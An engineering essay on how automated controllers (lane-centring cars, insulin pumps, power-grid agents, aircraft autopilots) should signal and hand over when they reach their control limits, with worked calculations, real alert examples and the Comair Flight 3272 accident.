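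If the load or the motor's temperature is unknown, the software should draw the limit as a shaded band, here from 1.6 to 3.0 m/s². The controller can certainly cope below the band and certainly can't above it. A temperature sensor narrows the band to a single mark at 3.0 m/s² when the motor is cool, and to between 1.6 and 2.0 m/s² when it is hot. The sensor therefore helps the driver more than any refinement of the drawing would.

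The display should also translate a shortage into a speed, which the driver can control. The highest speed at which the car can take a curve is the square root of the product of the limit and the radius. The software should calculate it using the low end of the band. The last column below gives this speed, rounded down, for a car now travelling at 108 km/h.

| Curve ahead | Demand | Motor | Limit drawn | Position of the bar | Speed for the curve |
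|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 m | 2.5 m/s² | cool | 3.0 | short of the mark | 118 km/h |
| 360 m | 2.5 m/s² | unknown | 1.6 to 3.0 | inside the band | 86 km/h |
| 360 m | 2.5 m/s² | hot | 1.6 to 2.0 | past the band | 86 km/h |
| 250 m | 3.6 m/s² | cool | 3.0 | past the mark | 98 km/h |
| 250 m | 3.6 m/s² | unknown | 1.6 to 3.0 | past the band | 72 km/h |

A driver doing 108 who sees the 118 in the first row may speed up, so the display should show a speed only when it is lower than the current speed.

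If a learned policy never steers as hard as the motor allows, the mark on the bar should be at the policy's own limit. If the policy switches rapidly between extremes, the solid part of the bar should show the average action over a second or so. Even with these adjustments, the bar doesn't measure competence. A policy that misreads a lane marking can steer out of the lane with most of its authority unused, and a driver who assumed that a short bar meant the policy was steering correctly would be worse off than one with no bar.

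Based on the rain drives, the outline for the curve ahead should disappear and leave an obvious gap when the camera loses the road. A frozen bar would look like a steady one, and a faded bar would only be harder to read. The solid part should continue, because the car can still measure its own acceleration. If the road may be slippery and the software has no good estimate of grip, the band should widen downwards.

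The driver needs more warning when the limit is uncertain. With 100 m of warning and one second to react, a driver at 30 m/s has 70 m in which to slow down. If the limit is known to be 3.0 m/s², the right speed for the 250 m curve is 27.4 m/s, and the driver can reach it by braking gently at about 1.1 m/s². If the limit might be 1.6 m/s², the driver has to slow to 20 m/s, which takes 3.6 m/s² and feels like an emergency. With 300 m of warning, braking at 0.9 m/s² is enough to reach 20 m/s. A camera with a range of 100 m may be adequate for a car that measures its motor's temperature, but a car that doesn't will need a map.

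## Deciding when to alert and what the alert should say

A bar on the dashboard helps only drivers who look at it. Other drivers need an alert, usually a sound with a short message. An earlier alert gives them more time but is more often false, and people who hear many false alerts tend to stop reacting to them.

### Before, at or after saturation

On the 250 m curve at 30 m/s, the example car falls 0.6 m/s² short of the lateral acceleration it needs, and its outer wheels reach the line after 1.7 seconds. Engineers often delay an alert with a persistence timer so that briefly reaching a limit doesn't trigger it. A one-second timer would leave this driver 0.7 seconds to react. If the camera detects the curve 90 m ahead, the alert can start three seconds before the car reaches it.

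Suppose the driver takes one second to react and then steers by hand at 4.6 m/s², which is 1 m/s² more than the curve requires. Let *T* be the time from saturation until the driver starts to steer. By then the car has drifted 0.3*T*² metres and is moving outwards at 0.6*T* metres per second. Stopping that movement takes another 0.18*T*² metres, so the car ends up 0.48*T*² metres from the centre of the lane. The car can drift 0.9 metres before its outer wheels touch the line.

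| Alert starts | Driver starts to steer | Furthest from centre | Outer wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| at saturation | after 1.0 s | 0.48 m | 0.42 m inside the line |
| after a 0.5 s timer | after 1.5 s | 1.08 m | 0.18 m over the line |
| after a 1 s timer | after 2.0 s | 1.92 m | 1.02 m over the line |

The longest timer that keeps this car in its lane is 0.37 seconds. A driver who takes 1.4 seconds to react crosses the line even without a timer.

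The early alert gives the same driver time to brake gently to 27.4 m/s, and the car then steers itself around the curve.

The drawback of alerting when the camera sees a tight curve ahead is false alerts. Suppose a car meets 1,000 curves, of which five exceed its steering limit, and the camera misjudges one in fifty of the others badly enough to set off an alert. The driver hears five correct alerts and about 20 false ones. An alert at saturation avoids most of these errors because it relies on what the steering is doing. A designer can use both alerts, with a soft tone when a tight curve comes into view and an insistent sound if the car then reaches its limit. The soft tone bothers the driver little if it turns out to be needless.

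### How large a shortfall, and for how long

A fixed timer treats every shortfall alike, although a large one carries the car to the line much sooner. The software can instead add up the shortfall over time and alert when the total passes a threshold:

accumulated shortfall = sum of (demand − applied action) × time step

The shortfall is the sideways acceleration the car is missing, so summing it over time gives the car's outward speed. With a threshold of 0.15 m/s, a gust that leaves the car 0.3 m/s² short for 0.3 seconds adds only 0.09 m/s and doesn't trigger an alert. The table compares the two rules at 30 m/s.

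| Curve | Shortfall | Time to reach the line | Left after a 1 s timer | Left after the accumulated alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 m | 0.1 m/s² | 4.2 s | 3.2 s | 2.7 s |
| 250 m | 0.6 m/s² | 1.7 s | 0.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 180 m | 2.0 m/s² | 0.95 s | none | 0.9 s |

On the mildest curve, the accumulated alert comes later than the timer alert, but the driver still has more than enough time to react. On the 180 m curve, it comes almost immediately but leaves less than the one second the driver needs to react, so only an alert before the curve can help. The demand in the formula has to be calculated from the road's curvature and the car's speed, not from the policy's command, which may stay just inside the limit.

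### Steering-limit alerts in real cars

When openpilot reaches its steering limit, it shows "Take Control" above "Turn Exceeds Steering Limit" and repeats a prompt sound. Its alert code lets engineers give any message a delay. The message about poor GPS reception is delayed by five minutes, and the one about invalid sensor data by one second. The steering-limit alert has no such delay, so any delay has to come earlier, in the code that checks whether the steering is saturated.

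Qodo's *Testing Lateral Control Saturation Behavior in openpilot* reproduces an automatic test of how openpilot detects steering saturation. The test simulates a Honda, a Toyota and a Nissan, which represent three methods of steering control. Each car travels at 30 m/s with nobody turning the wheel, and the controller receives a request for an impossibly tight turn. The test passes if the controller reports saturation after 1,000 updates. Keeping the driver's hands out of the test matters because openpilot doesn't count time at the limit while the driver is steering, when a message to take control would be unnecessary.

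At openpilot's 100 updates a second, the test lasts ten simulated seconds. A controller that took nine seconds to detect saturation would pass, although the invented car would have left its lane long before then. A team that copies this test should add a deadline, such as 0.3 seconds, and a second test that the alert stays off on an easy curve.

openpilot also ranks its alerts, and the steering-limit alert has a low priority. The prompt for a distracted driver ranks higher. A driver who is looking away when the steering runs out would therefore see "Pay Attention" and "Driver Distracted" instead. That may bring their eyes back to the road, but it doesn't tell them that the car is turning too little. Distracted drivers need the steering alert most, so a team should check which message they actually get.

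According to Mazda's *Steering Assist Limit Warning*, the car sounds a warning and displays the lane line on the side where steering assist is reaching its limit, to urge the driver to steer. A driver can take in a marked line faster than a sentence, and the mark also shows a direction, which openpilot's text does not. Mazda says the warning triggers when steering assist cannot keep the car within the lines. That could mean when the steering reaches its limit or when the wheels reach the line. On the 250 m curve, those moments are 1.7 seconds apart, so a buyer comparing systems should ask which one triggers the warning.

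The available descriptions of Tesla's alerts come from Tessie, which makes an app that tracks trips and firmware alerts for Tesla owners. They need confirmation from Tesla. Tessie's *APP_w040_autopilotAngleSaturated* describes an alert for a requested steering angle larger than the car permits at its current speed. Autopilot disengages and the car plays a chime, but no message appears. Tessie's *APP_w041_autopilotRateSaturated* covers the steering-rate limit and gives the message "Autopilot limited" with "Steering rate saturated".

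The second page gives two conflicting triggers for the alert. Its description refers to the steering rate that Autopilot requests, but its stated cause is the actual steering rate over the last 250 milliseconds. If a rate limiter is working, the requested rate can exceed the limit but the actual rate can't, so the two triggers would set off the alert at different times. If Tessie's descriptions are otherwise right, the driver gets no explanation when Autopilot disengages. When Autopilot only becomes limited, the driver gets an explanation in engineers' language, with no instruction.

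### A reason, an instruction or both

A driver with 1.7 seconds to react has no time to read why the car is drifting, so the instruction should come first, preferably as a sound or a spoken word. The reason can stay on the screen afterwards to help the driver recognise the next curve of that kind. Some reasons also imply the remedy. For example, openpilot has a message that steering is unavailable below a certain speed, and a driver who reads it knows both what happened and when the steering will return.

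"Take control" is a vague instruction when the car is running wide. The driver could steer more, brake or do both, and the right choice depends on what is limiting the steering. If the limit is the software cap or a hot motor, the tyres still have grip, and the driver can use it by turning the wheel. If the limit is the tyres, turning the wheel further achieves nothing, and the driver should have slowed down before the curve. The suggested wordings below are for the invented car at 108 km/h.

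| Curve to the left | What binds | What the driver can do | Possible message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m, dry, car already in it | software cap | steer by hand | "Steer left" |
| 250 m, dry, 90 m ahead | software cap | slow down | "Tight curve: slow to 98" |
| 360 m, packed snow, 90 m ahead | tyres | slow down | "Slippery curve: slow to 96" |

The software can choose between these messages only if it can identify which limit it has reached, which is another reason to compute each limit separately instead of storing only the lowest. The physics determines the instruction, but a team still has to test whether drivers understand the wording.

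### The MiniMed 670G: correct alerts that come too often

The MiniMed 670G is an insulin pump that Medtronic released in 2016 for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* describes it as the first commercially available hybrid closed-loop system. "Hybrid" means the pump adjusts the background supply of insulin, but the user must still program a dose for each meal. The pump's conventional controller reads a glucose sensor and changes the delivery rate every five minutes.

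The controller can reduce insulin delivery to zero, but it can't remove insulin it has already delivered. It also has a maximum delivery rate. After four hours at that rate, the pump alerts the user and requires a finger-prick blood glucose reading before it will continue in automatic mode.

Four hours is 48 adjustments in a row. A timer that long suits a pump better than a car because glucose usually takes hours to drift, while the car has 1.7 seconds. The pump's user also has to respond differently to the alert, by checking a measurement before doing anything else. If the sensor reads too high, the user's glucose is not really high and more insulin would be dangerous. If the sensor is right, the insulin may not be getting through, perhaps because the tube has a kink.

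An alert like this can be correct every time and still wear the user out. *Current Diabetes Technology* reports that 670G users have to prick a finger to calibrate the sensor every 12 hours and whenever else the pump prompts them. That makes at least 14 readings a week, even if the controller never reaches a limit. The alert can also come at a bad time. If a large dinner pushes delivery to its maximum at nine in the evening, the alert comes at one in the morning.

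A user who doesn't supply the reading loses automatic mode and its benefit. *New closed-loop insulin systems* summarises a three-month study of 30 adolescents and 94 adults. The share of time their glucose spent in the target range rose from 60 to 67 per cent in the adolescents and from 69 to 74 per cent in the adults. Across the whole group, the gain was 5.5 percentage points, or about 80 minutes a day. The study had no control group, so part of the gain may have come from the extra attention that trial participants receive. Still, 80 minutes a day is a fair estimate of the time in range that someone gives up by switching automatic mode off to stop the interruptions.

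*The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* notes that what makes a pump leave automatic mode differs from system to system, so a clinic can't assume that experience with one pump applies to another.

Medtronic's next system, the 780G, changed the controller as well as the alerts. It can give correction doses automatically, and users can adjust its glucose target. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* adds that the algorithm has adaptive insulin limits and that a newer sensor for the pump needs no finger pricks for calibration. The FLAIR trial compared the 780G with the previous system in adolescents and young adults. The 780G kept glucose in range for longer, with fewer system alerts and a similar amount of time at dangerously low levels.

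FLAIR shows that a system can give fewer alerts without its users spending more time at low glucose, though it compared whole systems and so can't show how much of the improvement came from the adaptive limits. A designer whose alerts are correct but frequent should therefore look at the limit before changing the wording or the volume. If the controller often reaches a limit and no harm follows, the limit may be too tight. Raising it also lets a faulty controller do more harm, so the designer has to weigh that risk against the benefit of fewer alerts.

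Drivers can have the same problem. If a commuter's route includes a 250 m bend, the hypothetical car will sound its alert twice every working day, about 450 times a year. Each alert is correct, but after the first week the driver learns nothing from them. Software that slowed the car before the bend would remove the need for the alert.

### Learned agents that had to ration their alarms

Power-grid operators have more time than a driver but many more things to watch. In 2019 RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid, launched the "Learning to run a power network" competitions. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the methods that came out of them. Participants submit software agents, many trained by reinforcement learning, that run a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The agents' cheapest action is to change how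 lines connect at a substation, which moves power away from overloaded lines. An overloaded line eventually disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, and the failure can spread into a blackout.

Headroom is hard to define for an agent that runs a power network, because it can choose among tens of thousands of switching actions. It has reached its limit when it can't find an action that will clear the overload. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which agents had to warn a human operator before that happened. An opponent in the simulation imitated faults by disconnecting about one line a day for two to eight hours.

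The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm cost one point. The budget held at most three points and grew by 1.5 points a day while the agent sent no alarm, so an agent that used up its budget had to wait 16 hours before it could send another. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. Later than that, the operator would have no time to study the problem, and the organisers regarded earlier alarms as not selective enough. The agent also had to name the area of the grid in danger, out of three. For each simulated week, the alarm score was:

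- 100 if no blackout occurred;
- 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| ÷ 25) if a valid alarm preceded the blackout, reduced by a third if it named the wrong area;
- −200 if a blackout occurred without a valid alarm.

This score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest. The competition had 100 participants. The two best agents each prevented a blackout in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four.

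The winner missed three blackouts, each time because its best alarm came only ten minutes ahead, which was too late to count. The runner-up also had three alarms at ten minutes, and a fourth at 75 minutes. Marot and colleagues found that late alarms often followed the loss of an important high-voltage line. An agent can't give half an hour's warning of an event it did not foresee, but it can warn that it couldn't cope if such an event happened.

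The agents were worse at naming the area. The individual scores that Marot and colleagues publish don't quite match their formula, but they all fit a version in which the timing error is squared. If that version is the one they used, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area. Guessing at random among three areas would have got about three right.

The winner also sent many alarms that no blackout followed. It averaged 0.63 a day, or roughly 80 over the 132 simulated days before its grid failed or the test weeks ended. That is about ten for each blackout. Some may have been reasonable, since the agent could have found a solution afterwards, but an operator would still have had to look into each one. The scoring did little to discourage such alarms, because a week without a blackout earned 100 points however many the agent sent.

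The winner did better than the runner-up partly because it looked ahead. It used a neural network to predict the effects of its actions, searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve the overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up relied more on fixed rules and reacted quickly to any overload. It had less than one point in its budget 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for the winner.

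Marot and colleagues also attached simple alarm rules to two other agents and ran each combination on 24 month-long scenarios, all of which ended in failure.

| Alarm rule | Valid alarms, agent that does nothing | Valid alarms, agent that searches for remedies |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus a simulation of losing further lines | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

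The rules work better for the agent that does nothing, because an uncorrected overload usually leads to failure. The more capable agent clears many overloads, so the same rule uses up its alarm budget on unnecessary alarms. An alert for a good controller therefore has to predict which problems that controller can't solve, rather than only measure the grid's condition.

These tests show that agents can time some of their alarms well, but no human operators took part, so the tests don't show that an operator would act correctly on the alarms. The alarm budget is a sensible way to make a team count its alarms during development, but in a working control room it would block the fourth alarm even if that alarm was correct. In Marot and colleagues' experiments, some alarms failed because the agent had no budget left.

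### Pricing a needless alert

The 2023 competition changed the task by requiring agents to raise an alert when they expected that they could not handle the loss of a line in the next hour. The consultancy Artelys won, and its white paper, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), gives the scores. The second-placed agent scored slightly higher than Artelys for running the grid (61.9 against 61.5) and clearly higher for using renewable energy (98.1 against 85.1), but Artelys scored higher for its alerts (61.1 against 49.0). RTE (2023) set the weights at 60 per cent for operation, 25 for alerts and 15 for renewables. With those weights, Artelys's lead on alerts put it 0.85 points ahead overall.

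RTE's software for training such agents penalizes needless alerts. *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* defines the reward an agent receives after the opponent disconnects a line.

| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had sent an alert | −1 | +2 |
| Agent had sent no alert | +1 | −10 |

Suppose the agent estimates the probability of a blackout at *p*. An alert earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and silence earns −10*p* + (1 − *p*). The alert is the better choice when *p* is more than 1/7, or about 14 per cent. An agent that follows this reward exactly will therefore alert in some situations where six alerts out of seven turn out to be needless. The threshold comes from two differences. When the grid survives, a needless alert is 2 points worse than silence. When it fails, a warning is worth 12 points:

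threshold = 2 ÷ (2 + 12)

The reward leaves out part of the operator's burden, because it does not penalize the agent for an alert about a line that stays connected, even though a person would still have to read that alert.

Later work has continued to predict agents' failures. A simple example agent from RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each line that the opponent can attack and alerts on the worst cases. Lehna and Hassouna (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, sorted failures into five types and trained models to detect them in advance. Their best model predicted failures with 82 per cent accuracy and distinguished survival from failure in 87 per cent of cases. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many needless alarms an operator would get. If the grid survived 80 times in 100, a model that always predicted survival would be 80 per cent accurate but would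 never warn anyone. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026), a project on AI assistants for operators of networks such as power grids, show an alarm function in its grid assistant.

A team designing a car can set its alert threshold in the same way. Suppose the invented car has no temperature sensor on its steering motor, and the motor is hot on 5 per cent of the occasions when the car approaches the 360 m curve at 30 m/s. A hot motor can't supply the 2.5 m/s² that the curve needs. With RTE's weights the threshold is 14 per cent, so the car never alerts, and on one approach in 20 it runs wide without a warning. If the team decides that warning of a real failure matters 100 times as much as avoiding a needless alert, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The car then alerts on every approach, and 19 alerts in 20 are needless. A temperature sensor would remove most of the needless alerts while keeping those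 for a hot motor.

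## Handing over control and overriding at the limit

Operators often take over after an alert about a controller's limit. A controller at its limit is applying the largest correction it can, so how well the handover goes depends partly on how the controller removes that correction. In January 1997, an autopilot over Michigan stopped applying a correction in the middle of a turn, and the aircraft was nearly upside down less than two seconds later.

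### Comair Flight 3272

Comair Flight 3272, a twin-turboprop Embraer EMB-120 with 29 people on board, was descending towards Detroit on autopilot. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice probably formed on the wings between 7,000 and 4,000 feet, and the pilots may not have been able to see it. They did not inflate the rubber boots that crack ice off the wings, probably because they did not notice any significant ice. Comair's procedures also told pilots to wait for a thicker layer. Ice makes a wing stall, or lose lift, at a higher speed, and air traffic control had just told the crew to slow to 150 knots.

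Air traffic control then asked for a left turn. The steepest bank this autopilot could command was 25°, give or take 2.5°.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:54:05 | The left turn begins |
| 15:54:10 | Bank is about 23° left at 156 knots; the autopilot starts turning the wheel back to the right, but the bank keeps growing |
| about 15:54:16 | Bank passes 30° |
| 15:54:21 | The captain mentions the low-speed indicator |
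| 15:54:24.1 | Bank passes 45° at 146 knots, with the wheel about 18° right; the autopilot disconnects |
| 15:54:25.9 | The wheel is about 19° left, the bank about 140° left and the nose 17° down |
| 15:54:29 | The nose is almost 50° down |

The cockpit recording ends 11 seconds later. Everyone on board died.

For 14 seconds, the autopilot turned the wheel right to counter a roll to the left. Its designers made it disconnect beyond 45° of bank because its sensors become less accurate in extreme attitudes. When it disconnected, the ailerons moved rapidly the other way, the wheel swung through 37°, and the aircraft rolled another 95°. On China Airlines Flight 006, the wheel only returned to the centre.

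The Comair pilots responded within a second, so slow reactions don't explain the outcome. Under certification guidance at the time, three seconds was a reasonable time for a pilot to correct an autopilot malfunction in cruise or descent, and one second was reasonable when manoeuvring.

The crew needed an earlier warning. Simulator tests after the accident indicated that pilots could have prevented the loss of control at any point up to the disconnection by reducing the angle at which the wings met the air. But nothing in the cockpit warned the crew when the bank went past the steepest angle the autopilot could command. The aircraft's bank-angle warning was set at 50°, five degrees beyond the point where the autopilot disconnected. Its maker, AlliedSignal, had originally chosen 40°, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked for 50° because it expected too many needless warnings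 during training manoeuvres. AlliedSignal told investigators that it could easily add a lower threshold, such as 30°, for when the autopilot was flying. On this flight, a warning at 30° would have come about eight seconds before the disconnection.

The NTSB also concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have noticed the growing force needed to hold the turn, and would have sped up or done something else to avoid losing control. Pilots with a light grip on the wheel while the autopilot was engaged might have felt the wheel moving, but not the force, because the autopilot's motor was supplying it.

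This finding is a judgement, since nobody could rerun the flight with the autopilot off. The best comparison is Westair Flight 7233, another EMB-120 whose pilots lost control in icing. They felt the aircraft shudder and disconnected the autopilot themselves before the bank became unusual. The aircraft rolled from side to side several times and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but they regained control. They had also switched on the de-icing boots, so the autopilot wasn't the only difference. The NTSB's probable cause for the Comair accident concerns the FAA's standards and procedures for flight in icing, not the autopilot.

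### What became of the recommendations

In recommendation A-98-97, the NTSB asked the FAA to require pilots of turboprop airliners to disengage the autopilot and fly by hand whenever they switch on the anti-ice systems. In A-98-98, it asked for an audible warning on new and existing airliners when bank or pitch exceeds the maximum the autopilot can command.

By the time AIN published *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009), the NTSB had repeated its advice to fly by hand many times, including in a July 2006 letter to the FAA after a Saab 340 went out of control. The version of the advice that Shannon quoted for the news site FlightGlobal makes an exception for "intermittent periods of high workload". The exception is understandable, because pilots value an autopilot most when they are busy. But it might have covered the Comair crew, who lost control during the busy period of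 preparing for an approach.

*Comair Flight 3272, N265CA*, the FAA's summary of the accident, describes how Brazil's aviation authority banned autopilot use in icing conditions on the EMB-120, then lifted the ban for aircraft with a low-speed alarm. The FAA also required such an alarm. The alarm warns of low airspeed, which preceded the upset, but doesn't show how much control effort the autopilot is using.

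In August 1999, the FAA proposed a policy statement, *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, that calls for alerting pilots before the autopilot disconnects. It describes how ice can gradually reduce control authority until the autopilot has none left and disengages, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that is out of trim and close to a stall. Commenters objected that some failures require immediate disconnection, so keeping the autopilot engaged while an alert sounds would prolong the harm. They also expected frequent false alarms, since some of the listed conditions occur in normal flight. The FAA agreed that a failure with no detectable onset needs no prior alert. The policy was not binding, and certification offices could decide not to apply it.

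The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a US group of companies and government agencies, later asked manufacturers to add bank-angle alerts and recovery guidance. According to *Bank Angle Alerting and Recovery Guidance Systems*, CAST closed the action because manufacturers had already met its intent on new types of aircraft. A-98-98 had also covered existing aircraft.

Another approach is to disconnect the autopilot briefly and periodically to find out what control input it has been holding. A safety alert from the NTSB describes an aircraft whose handbook requires this every 10 minutes in icing. Data from the aircraft's autopilot showed that the pilot had not done this before an upset, which he survived. Flight 3272 probably picked up its ice in less than four minutes, so even a pilot who follows the rule may find out too late.

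### What the operator receives

On the 250 m curve, the invented lane-centring car is 0.6 m/s² short of the lateral acceleration it needs while the controller keeps steering at its maximum of 3 m/s². If the controller disconnects in the same way and the wheels straighten at once, the shortfall grows to 3.6 m/s² and the outer wheels reach the line in 0.7 seconds instead of 1.7.

The table assumes that the driver takes one second to react and then steers at 4.6 m/s², as in the earlier calculation of alert timing.

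| What the controller does on reaching its limit | Drift after 1 s | Outward speed after 1 s | Furthest from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to zero at once | 1.80 m | 3.60 m/s | 8.3 m |
| Fades to zero over 2 s | 0.55 m | 1.35 m/s | 1.5 m |
| Stays at 3 m/s² until the driver steers | 0.30 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.5 m |

The car stays in its lane only if the outer wheels move less than 0.9 m, so only the last row is acceptable. In the first row, even a driver who used all the grip of dry tyres would end up about 3 m from the centre.

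A driver whose hands are already on the wheel may have been adding the missing 0.6 m/s² themselves. When the controller disengages, they suddenly have to supply all 3.6 m/s². People judge how hard to steer partly from the force they feel, and that force has just increased sixfold with no visible cause on the road.

The main remedy is to release the correction gradually, starting only when the operator is steering. If the correction then fades from 3 m/s² to zero over three seconds, the driver's share grows by 1 m/s² each second, which gives them time to adjust. The commenters' objection to the FAA's policy applies here too. If a fault makes the controller steer the wrong way, a gradual release prolongs the wrong steering, so the software must detect whether the controller is too weak or wrong before it disconnects.

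A jump can also occur when control passes to another controller, or back from the operator to the automation. Suppose the policy is applying 3 m/s² and a backup controller, which estimates the car's position slightly differently, would start at 2.2. Switching directly removes 0.8 m/s² in an instant. Control engineers avoid this with what they call bumpless transfer. They add an offset to the new controller's command so that it starts where the old one stopped, and then let the offset fade:

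offset at the switch = applied action − new controller's own command

Here the offset is 0.8. The formula has to use the applied action, not the old command. If the policy's command was 3.6, an offset based on that command would be 1.4, and the backup would start in saturation.

### Stored error

Many hand-written controllers keep a running total of past error, called an integrator. If a steady crosswind holds the car 10 cm off centre, the total grows until the extra steering brings the car back. During saturation, the total keeps growing even though the car cannot steer any further, which engineers call windup.

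Suppose a lane-centring controller calculates most of its command from the road's curvature, and an integrator adds 0.5 m/s² per second for each metre of error. On a long bend, the controller reaches its limit and the driver helps steer, but holds the car 0.4 m outside the centre for ten seconds. The integrator grows by 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 m/s². This has no effect in the bend because the controller is already at its limit. When the road straightens, the curvature part of the command disappears but the stored 2 m/s² remains. Just as the driver relaxes, the car steers towards what was the inside of the bend, as hard as a 450 m curve would require.

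The simplest fix is to stop adding to the total while the controller is at its limit and the error would push it further in the same direction. This works only if the software uses the limit that is actually in effect. If a hot motor can deliver only 2 m/s² but the software checks the command against its own cap of 3, it treats a command of 2.5 as unsaturated and the total keeps growing. The integrator therefore needs the measured applied action. It must also stop, or follow the driver's action, while the driver is steering. Otherwise it would accumulate the driver's deliberate departures from the centre as errors to correct.

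Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, explain that adaptive controllers are usually designed on the assumption that they have enough control authority. If an actuator weakens, the controller may respond to the resulting error as if its settings were wrong and keep changing them, which can make it unstable. Their design passes the difference between the requested and applied action to the model that sets the target. The target then moves towards what the weakened actuator can achieve, so the controller no longer learns from an error it could not have avoided.

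A learned policy with memory has no integrator that an engineer can find and freeze. It may carry a few hundred numbers from one step to the next, and these can represent anything that helped in training. If the policy was trained without the limit, its memory may register saturation as wind or a slow steering motor, and that estimate may persist after the bend. The policy would then oversteer on a straight road for the same reason as the wound-up integrator.

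This conclusion comes from reasoning about the mechanism, but a team can test it in simulation. The team holds the policy at its limit for one, five and twenty seconds, then returns the car to the centre of a straight lane. It then starts a second copy of the policy, with a fresh memory, in the same place and compares the two commands. The difference between them is the stored error, and the time it takes to disappear is how long the driver should expect odd behaviour after a takeover.

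If the difference is large, the team can give the policy the applied action as an input, so that it can distinguish a weak motor from a strong wind. The team can also include saturation and driver takeovers in training. Clearing the memory before the policy takes control again is easier, but it also discards useful estimates, such as the real delay of that car's steering. To keep the memory current, the team can run the policy in the background while the driver steers, with the driver's actions as its record of what the car did. The policy still has to be trained for this, because in ordinary training the recorded actions are always its own.

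### Choosing what to do at the limit

Handing over is often not the best response when a controller runs out of authority. The controller may instead be able to make the task easier. The company comma did this for the drive described in *A drive to Taco Bell* (2022), having promised a trip to a restaurant in an ordinary car without the driver taking over. At low speeds, openpilot did not have enough steering torque to take 90° turns as a person would. The driving model already slowed for sharp turns, but comma's engineers made the planner slow down further. They also set the model to its gentlest driving style, because its plans were then easier to carry out within the car's limits. This was a demonstration version, and comma planned to release the extra slowing once it understood the low-speed torque limits of the cars it supports.

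Slowing works well because the demand on the steering falls with the square of speed, but it has to start early. Under the limits given earlier for openpilot and its relatives, braking builds up by 2.5 m/s² each second, to a maximum of 3.5 m/s². If the invented car starts braking this way as it enters the 250 m curve, it still goes 1.0 m off centre and its outer wheels cross the line by 10 cm. If it starts half a second earlier, it goes only about 0.34 m off centre. The limit on how quickly braking builds up accounts for most of the difference, since brakes that reached 3.5 m/s² instantly would hold the car within 0.22 m of centre even if they started at the curve.

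Slowing down doesn't always make the task easier. Flight 3272 needed to fly faster, and the instruction to fly at 150 knots had made the autopilot's task harder. In some cases the task can't be made easier, as when an insulin pump has to handle a dinner its user has already eaten.

If demand can't come down in time, the controller can stay at its limit while the operator adds the rest. In the curve, the driver then has to supply 0.6 m/s² instead of 3.6. This is right when the controller is pushing the correct way but lacks strength. It would be wrong when the controller is pushing the wrong way, as the automation did in the 737 MAX crashes. It would also be wrong when the controller is oscillating, because the operator would be adding a steady correction to a command that keeps reversing. A driver who helps on a few bends may not know how much of the steering they are doing, so the display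 should keep showing the controller's part.

Switching to a simpler backup controller helps when the learned policy is the weak component. Suppose the trained policy never exceeds 2.5 m/s², although the car can reach 3. A hand-written backup can supply the missing 0.3 on a 321 m curve, which needs 2.8. It can't help on the 250 m curve, which needs more than 3, because the cap applies to both controllers. The backup also has to take over while the car can still recover, so the switch can't wait until the policy has visibly failed.

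Dehghani and colleagues simulated an electrical inverter with a controller of this general kind, which detects a fault and switches to the closest suitable design in a prepared set. The controller kept the voltage acceptable after the inverter lost half its capacity. After a further loss and a rise in demand, the voltage fell below 0.9 of its nominal value because no prepared design could restore the missing capacity.

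Complete handover is reserved for cases where the controller can't be trusted at all, such as a lane-centring system whose camera has lost the road, and for operators who have time to take over the whole task. A plant operator with ten minutes may well have enough time. For the driver in the 250 m curve, complete handover is the worst available response, as the first row of the table of releases shows.

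### What an override needs

An override is useful only if it gives the operator authority that the controller lacks. A designer can check this by finding where the operator's input enters the series of limits between the command and the road. The table compares a car whose steering wheel is connected to the front wheels by a mechanical shaft with a steer-by-wire car, whose steering wheel sends an electrical signal to the motor.

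| What limits the controller | Mechanical shaft | Steer-by-wire |
|---|---|---|
| Software cap | driver can exceed it | driver can exceed it if the signal joins after the cap |
| Safety filter | driver can exceed it | driver can exceed it if the signal joins after the filter |
| Hot motor | driver adds their own force | no extra steering |
| Tyre grip | no extra steering | no extra steering |

Where the table lists "no extra steering", telling the operator to take over the steering does not help. The operator needs another control, usually the brake.

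The operator also has to be able to use the override in the time left. In the 250 m curve, a driver who will steer at 4.6 m/s² has 1.37 seconds after saturation to notice the problem, decide what to do and begin steering. If the driver first has to press a button to disconnect the controller, and that takes half a second, only 0.87 seconds remain. Turning the wheel should therefore be enough to override the controller. Designers should also check that a weaker-than-average driver can supply the steering effort with one hand on the wheel and the power assistance reduced by a hot motor.

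Finally, the automation must not work against the operator. A lane-centring controller treats any departure from the centre as an error, including one that the driver chose. If the driver moves half a metre to the right to pass a cyclist, a controller that commands 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration per metre of error steers left with 1 m/s². The driver then has to steer right with 1.5 m/s² to accelerate right at 0.5 m/s². If the controller detects the opposing input and disconnects, the full 1.5 m/s² takes effect at once, three times what the driver intended.

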